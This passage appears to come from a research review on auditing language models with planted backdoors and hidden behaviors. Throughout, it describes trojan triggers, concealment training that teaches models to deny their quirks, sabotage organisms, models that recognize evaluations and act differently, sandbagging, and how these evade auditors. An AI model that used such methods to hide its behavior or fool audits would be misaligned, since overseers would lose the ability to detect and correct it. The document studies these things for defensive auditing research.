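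A bigger problem is that a small distance might be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause. Once any removal has made the model stop responding to the French trigger, the model continues the text in English, and its activations near the output will probably resemble those of every other model that doesn't respond to the trigger. The evidence would be more convincing if the distance in the first few steps, while the French trigger still worked perfectly, predicted which removals would suppress it later.

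### Removal in agents with several backdoors

Huang and colleagues found even broader transfer in their agents. In the models with two to four backdoors, they trained away one backdoor at a time, using examples in which the trigger appeared and the agent simply did its task. In 52 of 60 cases, the expression of another backdoor in the same model fell below 5%. Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses had the least effect on the others.

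Some of those 52 might have disappeared under any further training, because these backdoors were easy to erase. Planting a new, unrelated backdoor in an agent that already had one erased the old one about 56% of the time. (The paper's separate count of 44 survivors in 115 experiments implies 62%.) In agents with several backdoors, a new one erased each old one only 36% of the time, so backdoors seem to have been harder to erase when an agent had several. When one backdoor was deliberately removed, 87% of the others disappeared too, far more than when a new one was planted. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

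Many of the surviving backdoors had changed. In 19 of the experiments that started with one backdoor, the old trigger still worked but now set off the new backdoor's response. For example, an agent trained to delete a file when it saw one city's name, and later trained to transfer money when it saw another's, might transfer money in both cases. The training data partly explains this. Huang and colleagues taught the agents to write a short phrase acknowledging the type of trigger before acting, and all the city triggers used the same phrase. The old trigger still led to that phrase, but the new training had changed the action that followed it. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, the old response never survived intact.

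Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, use the same effect as a defense. They plant two known backdoors in a model that may contain an unknown one, then train the model to respond normally to the known triggers. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average expression of the unknown backdoors from 99.3% to 4.4%, while fine-tuning on clean examples lowered it only to 89.6%. Their explanation is that planting the known backdoors overwrites the unknown backdoor's answer, so all the triggers produce the same response and can be corrected together. In one model, they also found that activations for the old and new triggers clustered together in the last layer. But activations for triggers that lead to the same answer would probably be similar just before the output anyway. The method also deliberately pulls the known triggers together inside the network, so it causes some of the overlap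 itself.

### Why planting and removal give different answers

Joint training can hide interference between backdoors by repairing it. When researchers plant ten triggers together, the training data contains examples of all ten. If learning one trigger weakens another, later examples of the weakened trigger strengthen it again. Training to remove one trigger includes examples of only that trigger, so any damage to the others isn't repaired.

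It can't be the whole explanation, though. The image triggers that Li and colleagues planted in sequence overwrote one another even though the earlier examples were still in the data. In Bouger and colleagues' control run, the backdoors survived without any examples to maintain them. The French backdoor disappeared only when the researchers trained the model to ignore certain other triggers, so that training must have changed something the French backdoor depended on.

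The backdoors may share machinery that normal use doesn't expose. Tests that count how often each full trigger works wouldn't reveal this. If so, less ordinary tests should reveal the connection, and some do. "James" alone became much more effective when the model had learned similar names rather than distant ones, though the full trigger worked no better. The agents' old triggers also set off new responses, which would be hard to explain if each backdoor had its own path from trigger to response.

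Li and colleagues tested a defense for image classifiers that prunes neurons thought to carry the backdoor. When all ten triggers led to the same label, pruning cut their average expression from 98% to 10%. When the triggers led to randomly chosen labels, the average fell only from 88% to 79%. Triggers with the same response may share a part that pruning can remove, while triggers with different responses share much less. If so, the three-trigger experiment with "James Bond" would be a poor test of independence, since its triggers probably shared the most important part.

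Another explanation for the removal results is that removal training may teach the model a new, general rule, such as "if three strange words appear in a text, ignore them and carry on". The backdoors could then have been separate until the researchers tried to remove one. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since all eight triggers have the same form. Transfer in Llama 3.1 8B grew when the researchers raised the learning rate or put the trigger into more of the texts. One would expect this if the model were learning a general rule more thoroughly, but transfer would probably also grow if heavier training did more damage to parts the backdoors share.

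The fixed-sentence backdoors count against the rival explanation, because their triggers are also three strange words. A general rule to ignore such words should have disabled the Bob and Alice backdoors too, unless they were so strong that a partial loss didn't show. The researchers also replaced the trigger for the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still weakened the French one noticeably, although their triggers no longer looked alike. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-sentiment one. The researchers tested only one pair this way, and they describe it as a poor candidate for strong transfer.

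Shared machinery probably explains part of the link between the backdoors, particularly between French and German. Earlier work on the Gaperon models, which Bouger and colleagues cite, found that the language triggers largely use attention heads that normally control the output language. But experiments that remove backdoors by training can't fully distinguish a link that already existed from one that the training created. A cleaner test would avoid training, so that the model couldn't learn a rule about strange words. Researchers could find the components that the French backdoor needs, switch them off, and see whether the German or capital-letter backdoor fails too.

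Either way, the order of training matters when building a model organism with several behaviors. The concealment training in *AuditBench*, for example, includes demonstrations of the single planted behavior. With three behaviors, it would need demonstrations of all three. Otherwise, an auditor might miss a behavior because the model no longer had it.

### What short triggers leave out

Flattery and deference to users who are wrong are both forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training away flattery may also reduce this deference, but the backdoor experiments offer little support for this, even if removing one backdoor usually removes others.

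Their removal method depends on having a trigger. The researchers insert three words, keep everything else the same, and train the model to ignore those words. Sycophancy has no such trigger. It can appear in feedback on a poem, an argument about politics or advice about quitting a job, and whether praise for a poem is flattery depends on the poem. Training sycophancy away means changing the model's replies across a wide range of conversations. If deference also fell, the two tendencies might share a cause, or the new training replies might simply have contained less deference.

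The responses are also unusually clear-cut. A text is either in French or not, and an unmodified model almost never switches to French in the middle of an English text about storing data. Praise, by contrast, comes in degrees, and an unmodified model already gives some. Of the eight backdoors, the two that steer sentiment come closest to a diffuse tendency, but describing something pleasant after three odd words is still very different from adjusting one's opinions to please someone.

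It is also unclear whether diffuse tendencies would affect one another more or less than backdoors do. They may rely on broad parts of the model, such as an estimate of what the user wants, which would make transfer stronger. But they lack the common form that rare-word triggers share, and if that form explains much of the transfer between backdoors, transfer between tendencies would be weaker. In Lyu and colleagues' image-generator results, stacking degraded style backdoors more than it degraded object backdoors, which is weak evidence that less sharply defined behaviors interfere with one another more.

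Researchers could test this with behaviors from existing testbeds. They would plant flattery and deference in the same model, train the flattery away, and measure deference before and after. As a control, they would give a copy of the model with both behaviors the same amount of further training on conversations that prompt neither. They would also need to score deference on a scale, because a yes-or-no cutoff could hide a partial loss, as choosing the most likely token may have done for Bob and Alice.

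## Can auditors find every behavior planted in one model?

Human auditors have found every behavior planted in one model, but only when they could search training data that described the behaviors. Without such data, people and AI agents have found some of the behaviors, or have shown only that something was wrong with the model.

These searches are hard to compare because researchers count success differently. Suppose a model has n unrelated planted behaviors, and an audit finds each with probability d, regardless of what else it finds. Then

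P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ,

P(all) = dⁿ.

If an auditor has a 60% chance of finding each behavior independently (d = 0.6), its chances of finding at least one behavior and of finding all of them are both 60% for a model with one behavior. For a model with five, it finds at least one 99% of the time and all five only 8% of the time, so its score depends heavily on which result counts as success. If the behaviors have a common cause, researchers can also ask whether the auditor identified it. An auditor could identify the cause after finding only a few of the behaviors, or could list every behavior without understanding why the model has them.

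### A thousand trojans in one language model

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, used language models with 1,000 backdoors, or trojans, each. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, there were 100 target texts with ten triggers each. Entrants received all the target texts, so they already knew what the backdoors made the model say. They also received the triggers for 20 of the texts, and had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80 using the model's weights and up to two days of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

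The organizers scored each entry in two ways. One score measured whether the entrant's inputs made the model produce the target text. The other, recall, measured how closely those inputs resembled the planted triggers. For a given target, let Y be the set of true triggers and X the set of guesses. Then

Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over the true triggers y, the maximum is over the guesses x, and BLEU is a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

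On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because unrelated sentences often share a few words. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts this random baseline at about 0.14.

With a recall of 0.167, the winners may have found far fewer than one trigger in six, because triggers they missed could still score above zero by accident. If every missed trigger scored 0.14 this way, exact matches for about 3% of the triggers would raise the average to 0.167. If accidental matches scored 0.17, the winners may not have recovered a single trigger. Another method in the competition scored 0.131 for recall while almost never producing the target texts, so success on one measure is weak evidence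 of success on the other.

The main difficulty was that many inputs other than the planted triggers also produced the target texts. Maloyan and colleagues report that the planted triggers often scored worse than some nearby inputs, so a search that started from a true trigger could improve its score by moving away from it. Any working input is enough for someone who wants to break a model, but an auditor who wants to know what somebody planted needs the original trigger, and the winning method gave almost no information about it.

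One team found signs that the trojans were connected. Its search for a trigger for one target went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. This fits the removal experiments, in which backdoors with different responses seemed to share mechanisms. But it may only mean that fine-tuning had made the model unusually sensitive to texts of that kind. Either way, the shortcut helped the team find inputs that worked, which were already easy to find, but not the original triggers.

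Maloyan concludes that developers should concentrate on checking training data because auditing a finished model for trojans is so severely limited. That seems reasonable for arbitrary text triggers. But the competition had no comparison model with only one or ten trojans, so it provides no evidence on whether the number of trojans was part of the problem.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

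Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and tested whether people could identify the triggers. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any picture a bullfrog. Four were visual styles. Redrawing a picture in the style of elephant skin, for example, made the classifier label it ice cream. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier label the picture a cicada.

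The researchers used nine tools that produce images likely to cause a particular wrong label. They showed the images to ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool enabled people to choose correctly more than half the time. The group that saw images from all nine tools did best, but by a margin small enough that it could be due to chance.

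None of the tools revealed the style triggers, even though the triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images. A trojan can therefore work reliably and still be hard to find. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

The test effectively audited each of the classifier's 12 trojans separately. The researchers directed the tools at each affected label in turn, and participants knew that every question had a right answer. Nobody had to work out how many trojans there were, which of the 1,000 labels they affected, or when to stop searching. A competition based on the same benchmark followed in 2024.

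### Fifty-two habits with one aim

Anthropic's audit of the model with 52 odd habits came much closer to testing whether auditors can find every planted behavior. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and left out the other five. The finished model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit.

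The main evidence that the habits have a common cause is that the other five appeared. They shouldn't have if the model had learned 47 separate habits.

One objection is that the documents described all 52 errors, and training on documents can plant a behavior without demonstrations. Results from the open replication largely answer this objection. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it to exploit 46 of the errors. They held out five, and the remaining one, the penalty for admitting to flaws in training, had its own stage of training. After practicing on the 46 errors, the model exploited the five held-out ones more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

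Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about how it was made. Three teams also had a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 habits and asked for its root cause and a list of other bad behaviors that the model showed "for the same reason." A correct answer had to explain that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and it had to list the 52 errors. The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed.

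The question gave the teams a considerable hint, because it revealed that the habit had a cause and that other habits shared that cause. An auditor investigating a commercial model would not have this information.

### From habits to cause

Teams could see many of the habits just by chatting with the model, but finding some of them doesn't seem to have led the teams to the aim. Chocolate in a sushi recipe, for example, looks strange rather than dangerous, and the model explained that it adds depth of flavor. The model's statements about itself were better clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when auditors started its reply with words suggesting hidden reasoning, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

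Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. The best team found it after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team prompted the model about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, then used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features were active. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well, so the team may not have needed to look inside the model.

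The teams with the documents found the cause and the list almost together. They could read about the errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The fourth team had the same model and habits to work with, but no documents. Its result comes from only one team, which may have been less skilled or less lucky. But Shenoy and colleagues' adapter also uncovered habits in the replica without revealing the aim.

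Anthropic traced one habit to its cause using the model's internal features. While the model wrote a recipe for a chocolate omelette, some of the active features concerned errors in reward models. By switching these features on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Searching the training data for text similar to the recipe returned only more recipes. Sheshadri and colleagues note, however, that the original autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents, which may have made the relevant features easier to find.

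A common cause can help auditors because any habit they notice may lead them to it. Suppose an auditor has only a 5% chance of noticing each of the 52 habits, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, but the expected number is fewer than three. That leaves about 50 to find, but if the habits have a common cause, the two or three already noticed may be enough to identify it and guide the search for the rest.

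Identifying the cause doesn't always reveal the individual behaviors, though. An auditor who knew only that the model does whatever reward models like couldn't deduce that it would put chocolate in sushi, because the researchers had invented the errors and chosen them fairly arbitrarily. The documents supplied the specific behaviors. If a model secretly favored one country, by contrast, an auditor who discovered that aim could guess how it would answer questions about trade or borders. Anthropic cautions that real training data may not contain a small subset that explains everything wrong with a model. Without one, an auditor might identify the cause and still miss most of the behaviors.

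### AI agents and the same model

Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of four would succeed would be 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%. Pooling therefore did about as well as making four independent attempts and always recognizing a right answer among them. If the researchers pooled more than four agents at a time, either the agents often made the same mistakes or pooling sometimes missed a right answer that an agent had found. Anthropic also used this problem while developing the agent, so it warns that the results may not be representative.

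In one investigation that Anthropic published, an agent tried to list every behavior in a model with 52 planted ones. After 780 turns, it had reported more than 139. The transcript is labeled a win, but even if all 52 are on the list, they make up at most 37% of it. Four entries are about adding population figures. Others describe ordinary chatbot habits, such as giving several examples when one would do, and a few aren't behaviors at all.

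The agent also changed its explanation of the cause. Early on, it suspected that training with a reward model had given the model a commercial bias. It then blamed the fictional research it found in the training data. By the end, it believed that somebody had trained the model on coordinated fabrications across almost every field of knowledge, because it had seen the habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, which it reasoned that research on reward models would never cover. But a model that adds atomic numbers whenever chemistry comes up will probably do so in a conversation about bees too. The agent seems to have mistaken the spread of a few habits for evidence of many more fabrications.

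Its final answer describes where the habits came from but not what the model was trying to achieve. Both are reasonable meanings of "cause", but they lead to different repairs. Someone who knew only about the fabricated documents might remove them and train again. Knowing the model's aim would also give them reason to worry about how it would behave when it learned of a new error in a reward model.

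Anthropic built a second agent that searched broadly by running hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviors. Each target model seems to have had one behavior, so this result is closer to an average detection rate for single behaviors than to finding 70% of the problems in one model. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. A third agent, which builds tests for a behavior researchers have already named, distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. It struggled mainly with a few subtle or rare behaviors. Checking for a known problem may therefore be easier than discovering it, though the agents' tasks were too different to compare directly.

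### What the replication adds

The replication lets auditors test some of these methods on an openly available model. Sheshadri and colleagues found the replica harder to audit from the outside than the original. When Anthropic made the original model write the user's messages, 1.2% of samples contained information about reward-model errors. When Anthropic had it continue a description of an assistant's strange behavior, 11.4% did. Both methods almost always failed on the replica after concealment training.

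Inside the replica, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model exploited different errors, for example by quoting a country's population, recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents describing the errors. An auditor who noticed this might realize that the habits belonged together. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so the auditor might instead dismiss it as irrelevant. Nobody has tested which is more likely, because the researchers didn't run an auditing game.

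They also found that the training method affects whether the habits have a common cause. Their main method trained the model to prefer answers that exploited many errors over answers that exploited few, using pairs of the two. A model trained only to imitate the answers with many errors generalized less well to the held-out errors. Two models could therefore show the same 46 habits while only one had a general aim behind them, and a correct audit of the other would look more like a list of separate habits.

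### Several kinds of sabotage

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, making harmful changes to code or giving unhelpful answers. One learned from examples of flagrant sabotage, and the other two from examples meant to be subtle. To supply a motive, they also trained one of those two on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. None of the three was trained to hide its sabotage from auditors. Two benign models served as controls.

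An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was.

The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only the flagrant saboteur. In its notes on individual transcripts, the agent almost always flagged sabotage by the other two, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that other erratic behavior, which even the benign models showed, may have obscured it. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 transcripts, if 20 contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for misbehavior while the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.06. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest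 scores.

A model with several planted behaviors could cause the same problem. If one behavior is common and mild and another is rare and severe, an average will mostly measure the common one. A ranking of the worst transcripts would still show the rare behavior if the agent rated it as worse.

Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if the baseline had been the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the two benign models also scored much worse than the ordinary version, so that comparison would show that something was wrong without distinguishing sabotage from general erratic behavior.

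The auditor only had to decide whether each model was a saboteur. A single clear case of deleted data would have been enough, even if the auditor never found the harmful code changes or the motive. The auditor did miss that one saboteur, given the unfinished sentence "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. This did not hurt the auditor's result, but it could have mattered a great deal in an audit meant to list every kind of sabotage.

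### When the scoring expects one answer

What counts as a correct answer differs widely between these studies:

| Study | Planted in each model | What a correct answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and colleagues | 1,000 trojans | Inputs that work and resemble the true triggers |
| Casper and colleagues | 12 trojans | The right trigger for each, from eight options |
| Anthropic | 52 habits with one aim | The cause and the full list |
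| Treutlein and colleagues | Several kinds of sabotage, or none | "Saboteur" or "benign" |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One behavior | One correct description in ten guesses |
| *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* | One behavior, or none | One description, or "none" |

Some of these rules would fail on a model with several unrelated behaviors. The clearest example is the blind audit in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, whose instructions tell the AI auditor that the model may have "exactly one specific hidden behavior" or none, and that the auditor should commit to the most likely behavior even if the evidence is weak.

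The instructions also tell the auditor that a model with a real quirk tends to name the same behavior repeatedly, while a model without one invents goals that change from answer to answer. But a model with five planted behaviors might truthfully confess to a different one in each answer. An auditor following the instructions would then count that variety as evidence that the model has no quirk.

The grading has the same limitation. A second AI model compares the auditor's description with one true behavior and must mark a description of any other behavior as wrong. Adding a second behavior to the answer key would help only if the auditor could give more than one answer.

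Allowing more answers creates a different problem, because auditors also report behaviors that aren't there. In one version of the test, the system prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a special goal. After reading 50 answers from an unmodified Llama model, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that there was no hidden quirk. Usually it reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up. With milder prompts, it correctly found nothing in about half the cases. An auditor that so readily reports one false behavior in an unmodified model would probably report several if asked for a complete list.

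### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have planted different numbers of behaviors in otherwise similar language models and measured how often auditors find each one. Recent work tends to study behaviors separately. For example, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a separate training set for each behavior, such as replying in French after a hidden trigger, and includes a control model with no planted behavior.

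Comparing the existing audits can't replace that experiment, because they differed in what information the auditors had as well as in the number of planted behaviors. The three human teams that succeeded with 52 habits had documents describing every habit. The trojan hunters, who failed with 1,000 backdoors, had no such record of the 800 triggers they were looking for.

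## Can one planted behavior hide another?

Researchers who use one planted behavior to hide another most often use denial, which every *AuditBench* model learns through concealment training. Denial seems to work much better against auditors who rely on what a model says about itself than against those who watch what it does. Auditors have also missed planted behaviors because something more striking distracted them, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of planting a distraction in the model.

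### Two behaviors in every model

Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each of their 14 behaviors. They planted the behavior with transcripts or synthetic documents, then added either the milder concealment training or the stricter kind that also penalizes confessions.

Concealment training reduced confessions more in models whose behaviors were planted with documents than in those whose behaviors were planted with transcripts. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. After the stricter version of the training, the rates were about 2% and 1%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its behavior can often describe it, but one trained only on examples of the behavior may be unable to.

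Experiments in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* suggest that a model trained to imitate another can learn its planted behavior without fully learning to deny it. The researchers took models whose behaviors had been planted with documents and which had received the milder concealment training, and collected their answers to ordinary chat requests. They trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate those answers, then asked it about itself. Under the system prompt that drew out the most confessions, the original models confessed in about 22% of answers and the imitators in 65% at their peak. When the original model had no planted behavior, its imitator almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviors, so imitation alone doesn't usually produce confessions.

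For some behaviors, the imitator's confession rate rose early in training and then fell. The researchers suggest that the imitator learned the behavior quickly and the denial more slowly. The fall largely disappeared when the original model had never been trained to conceal its behaviors, which supports this explanation.

The extra confessions helped an AI auditor that didn't know what to look for. It identified at least the topic of the behavior 78% of the time from three of an imitator's answers, compared with 38% for the original models. The auditor saw only answers to questions about the model itself, so most of the gap probably comes from the original models' denials.

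Imitating the models with stricter concealment training revealed much less. The researchers think these models have lost much of their ability to describe their own behavior. If so, the stricter training taught denial and also removed some of the knowledge the model was supposed to deny. An auditor might overcome denial with a tool that makes the model more candid, but the tool can't recover an answer the model no longer has.

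### From 51.3% to 22.2%

In *AuditBench*, an AI agent audited each model 16 times by chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 additional tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-planted models with the milder concealment training and 22.2% of audits of transcript-planted models with the stricter training. Both figures are from the current results, for which Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models that had the stricter concealment training after finding an error in the training data.

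Better concealment can't take credit for the whole 29-point difference, because the planting method changed too. The results for the agent with chat alone make it possible to separate the two roughly. With the milder concealment training, this agent succeeded in 40.2% of audits of document-planted models and about 34% of audits of transcript-planted ones. Its average over all four types of model was 35.5%. Each type accounts for the same number of audits, so the two types with stricter concealment must average

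(4 × 35.5% − 40.2% − 34%) / 2 ≈ 34%,

compared with 37% for the two types with milder concealment. With 448 audits on each side, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

A small difference makes sense if an agent that can only chat with the model detects most behaviors by observing them. For example, a model that flatters everyone will flatter the agent whether or not it would admit to doing so.

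Stricter concealment had a larger effect on white-box tools. On document-planted models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 points over chat alone when concealment was mild, and lowered it by 3.5 points when concealment was strict. The planting method was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the change. Three of the five tools read the model's activations on generic questions an investigator might ask, which are the questions that concealment training targets.

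The most successful tool largely avoided the denial by having the audited model continue text outside the chat format. An auxiliary model writes the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continues them. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-planted models with mild concealment and 82.6% with strict concealment. Concealment training had changed what the model said as an assistant, but the tool could still elicit much of what it had learned from the documents. The tool helped much less with transcript-planted models, which had no such documents to reproduce. When those models also had strict concealment, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

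Shenoy and colleagues address denial more directly with their adapter, which makes a model describe its own behaviors. They report that an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of *AuditBench* audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The text-completion tool reaches 58% in the current *AuditBench* results, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same version of the models.

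None of these figures measures the effect of adding denial, because all 56 models have concealment training. To measure it, researchers would need to audit the same models before and after that training and check that it hadn't weakened the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every finished model shows its behavior more strongly than unmodified Llama does, but a model could pass that check and still show the behavior much less than it did before concealment training.

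### Chasing something else

The clearest evidence that distraction can hide a behavior comes from an *AuditBench* condition that gave the agent more information about the same models. Petri, an automated auditing tool, had already held about 318 conversations with each model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 that an AI judge rated most concerning or bizarre.

These summaries helped agents find deference to users, but made them much worse at finding another behavior, withholding information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified this behavior in 60 of 64 audits by chat alone, but in only 37 of 64 with the summaries. The models were identical in both conditions, so the drop can't be due to a change in how they express the behavior.

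Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so the summaries probably contained a lot of dramatic behavior unrelated to animals.

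Honesty steering lowered the agent's success rate even more, from 35.5% to 22.3%. This tool gives the agent each of the model's replies twice, once as normal and once steered toward honesty. The steered replies often included false confessions of misalignment, which agents then investigated. The agent still had all the normal replies, so it lost no information, but it couldn't tell which of the added claims to ignore.

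The unmodified model also produces false leads, such as an invented goal of keeping users engaged. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the judge counted 9% of unmodified Llama's answers as confessions to seeking an emotional bond with users and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion, although nobody had planted either behavior.

Such inventions can raise or lower the detection rate. Talk of user engagement misleads the auditor when the model was trained to favor Russia's interests, but it can lead to a correct guess for the wrong reason when the model was trained to form emotional bonds. Because *AuditBench* allows ten guesses, an agent can include the false lead in its answer and still succeed, so the false lead mainly wastes the agent's time.

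Agents also mistook a planted behavior for a more familiar one. One organism becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but agents called it sycophancy, a label that fits many chatbots, and didn't investigate why the enthusiasm kept growing.

### When the model recognizes the test

An audit can also keep a behavior from appearing if the model detects that its work is being checked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review their replies. One ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, and another leaves tasks unfinished. An auditor who never suggests that the replies go unreviewed would see a normal model.

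In these organisms, the researchers control the cue and know when it is present. A model that infers on its own whether it is being tested is harder to study, because researchers can't see what it has inferred and need a way to reveal it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which Hua, Qin and colleagues planted two properties in 2025. The model treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. It also writes type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects) during tests but not in deployment. When the researchers steered the model's activations toward deployment, it wrote fewer type hints.

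The experiment needs both properties. If the model wrote type hints in all its code, a steering vector that stopped them might only have changed its programming style. If it recognized the company but behaved the same everywhere, researchers couldn't tell whether steering had changed how it interpreted the situation. With both properties, they can give the model an input it should treat as a test and check from its output whether it does.

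This model shows the planted behavior when it recognizes a test, and steering it toward deployment suppresses the behavior. In a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, the same steering should bring the misbehavior out, which is what an auditor would want. The type-hint result makes this plausible, but a harmless coding habit may be easier to switch than a behavior the model was also trained to conceal.

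Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model that isn't limited to code. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 documents describing X100, a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training added a second behavior that conceals the model's recognition of a test. The model stopped discussing tests or the sign in its written reasoning, but still put the sign in its answers.

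The share of answers containing the sign depended heavily on what the system prompt said about the situation:

| Prompts | Told only that it is an X100 model | Also told it is being evaluated | Also told it is not being evaluated | Steered toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
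| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the sign, even on multiple-choice questions that look exactly like a test, so the sign depends on more than the format of the question. Steering nearly eliminated the sign on harmful requests but left it in nine out of ten answers to knowledge questions. An auditor who had checked the steering only on harmful requests would have overestimated how well it worked.

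The training also shows that a model can mention tests less often while still recognizing them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the original Qwen model noted in 44.5% of its reasoning that it seemed to be answering test questions. The trained model did so in only 11%, yet put the sign in 63.2% of its answers, so anyone who read only the reasoning would think it had mostly stopped recognizing tests. A similar gap may exist in deployed models, since the UK AI Security Institute found that a newer Claude model recognized tests more often when asked but mentioned them less often unprompted.

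The sign's absence is weaker evidence than its presence. In tool-use tasks, the model added the sign in at most 6.3% of its answers, even when the prompt said it was being evaluated. The sign also tracks whether a prompt looks like a test question better than it tracks suspicion about the asker's intent. Across individual prompts, its rank correlation with the original model's remarks about test questions was 0.42, compared with −0.09 for remarks about the intent behind a request. Harmful requests mostly prompted remarks about intent, which may be why they rarely produced the sign unless the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

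### Playing dumb

A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities, distorts measurements of anything that depends on those abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to work out which two. Using conversations, varied prompts and white-box lie detectors, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that one of the sandbaggers was the only model fit to deploy. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

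Sandbagging could lead developers to underestimate what a model can do and release it with too few safeguards. It could also interfere with audits for other behaviors. For example, one *AuditBench* behavior is to put exploitable flaws into code that scores an AI's performance. If the same model were sandbagging on programming, an auditor would see a lot of bad code and might mistake the planted flaws for incompetence. The measured expression rate could also fall, since the flaws are hard to recognize in a program that doesn't work.

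Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct solution restored the performance of both sandbaggers, though they established this for one of them only after the contest. Such training can help auditors measure ability, but it can erase other planted behaviors, as new training did in the backdoor experiments. Auditors should therefore train a copy and keep the original for the rest of the audit.

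The first team also planted harmless habits in two honest models and one sandbagger to confuse the auditors. Some models used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and another switched languages while reasoning. The double negatives and repeated options set off the lie detectors. The auditors could see this but had no reliable way to correct for it.

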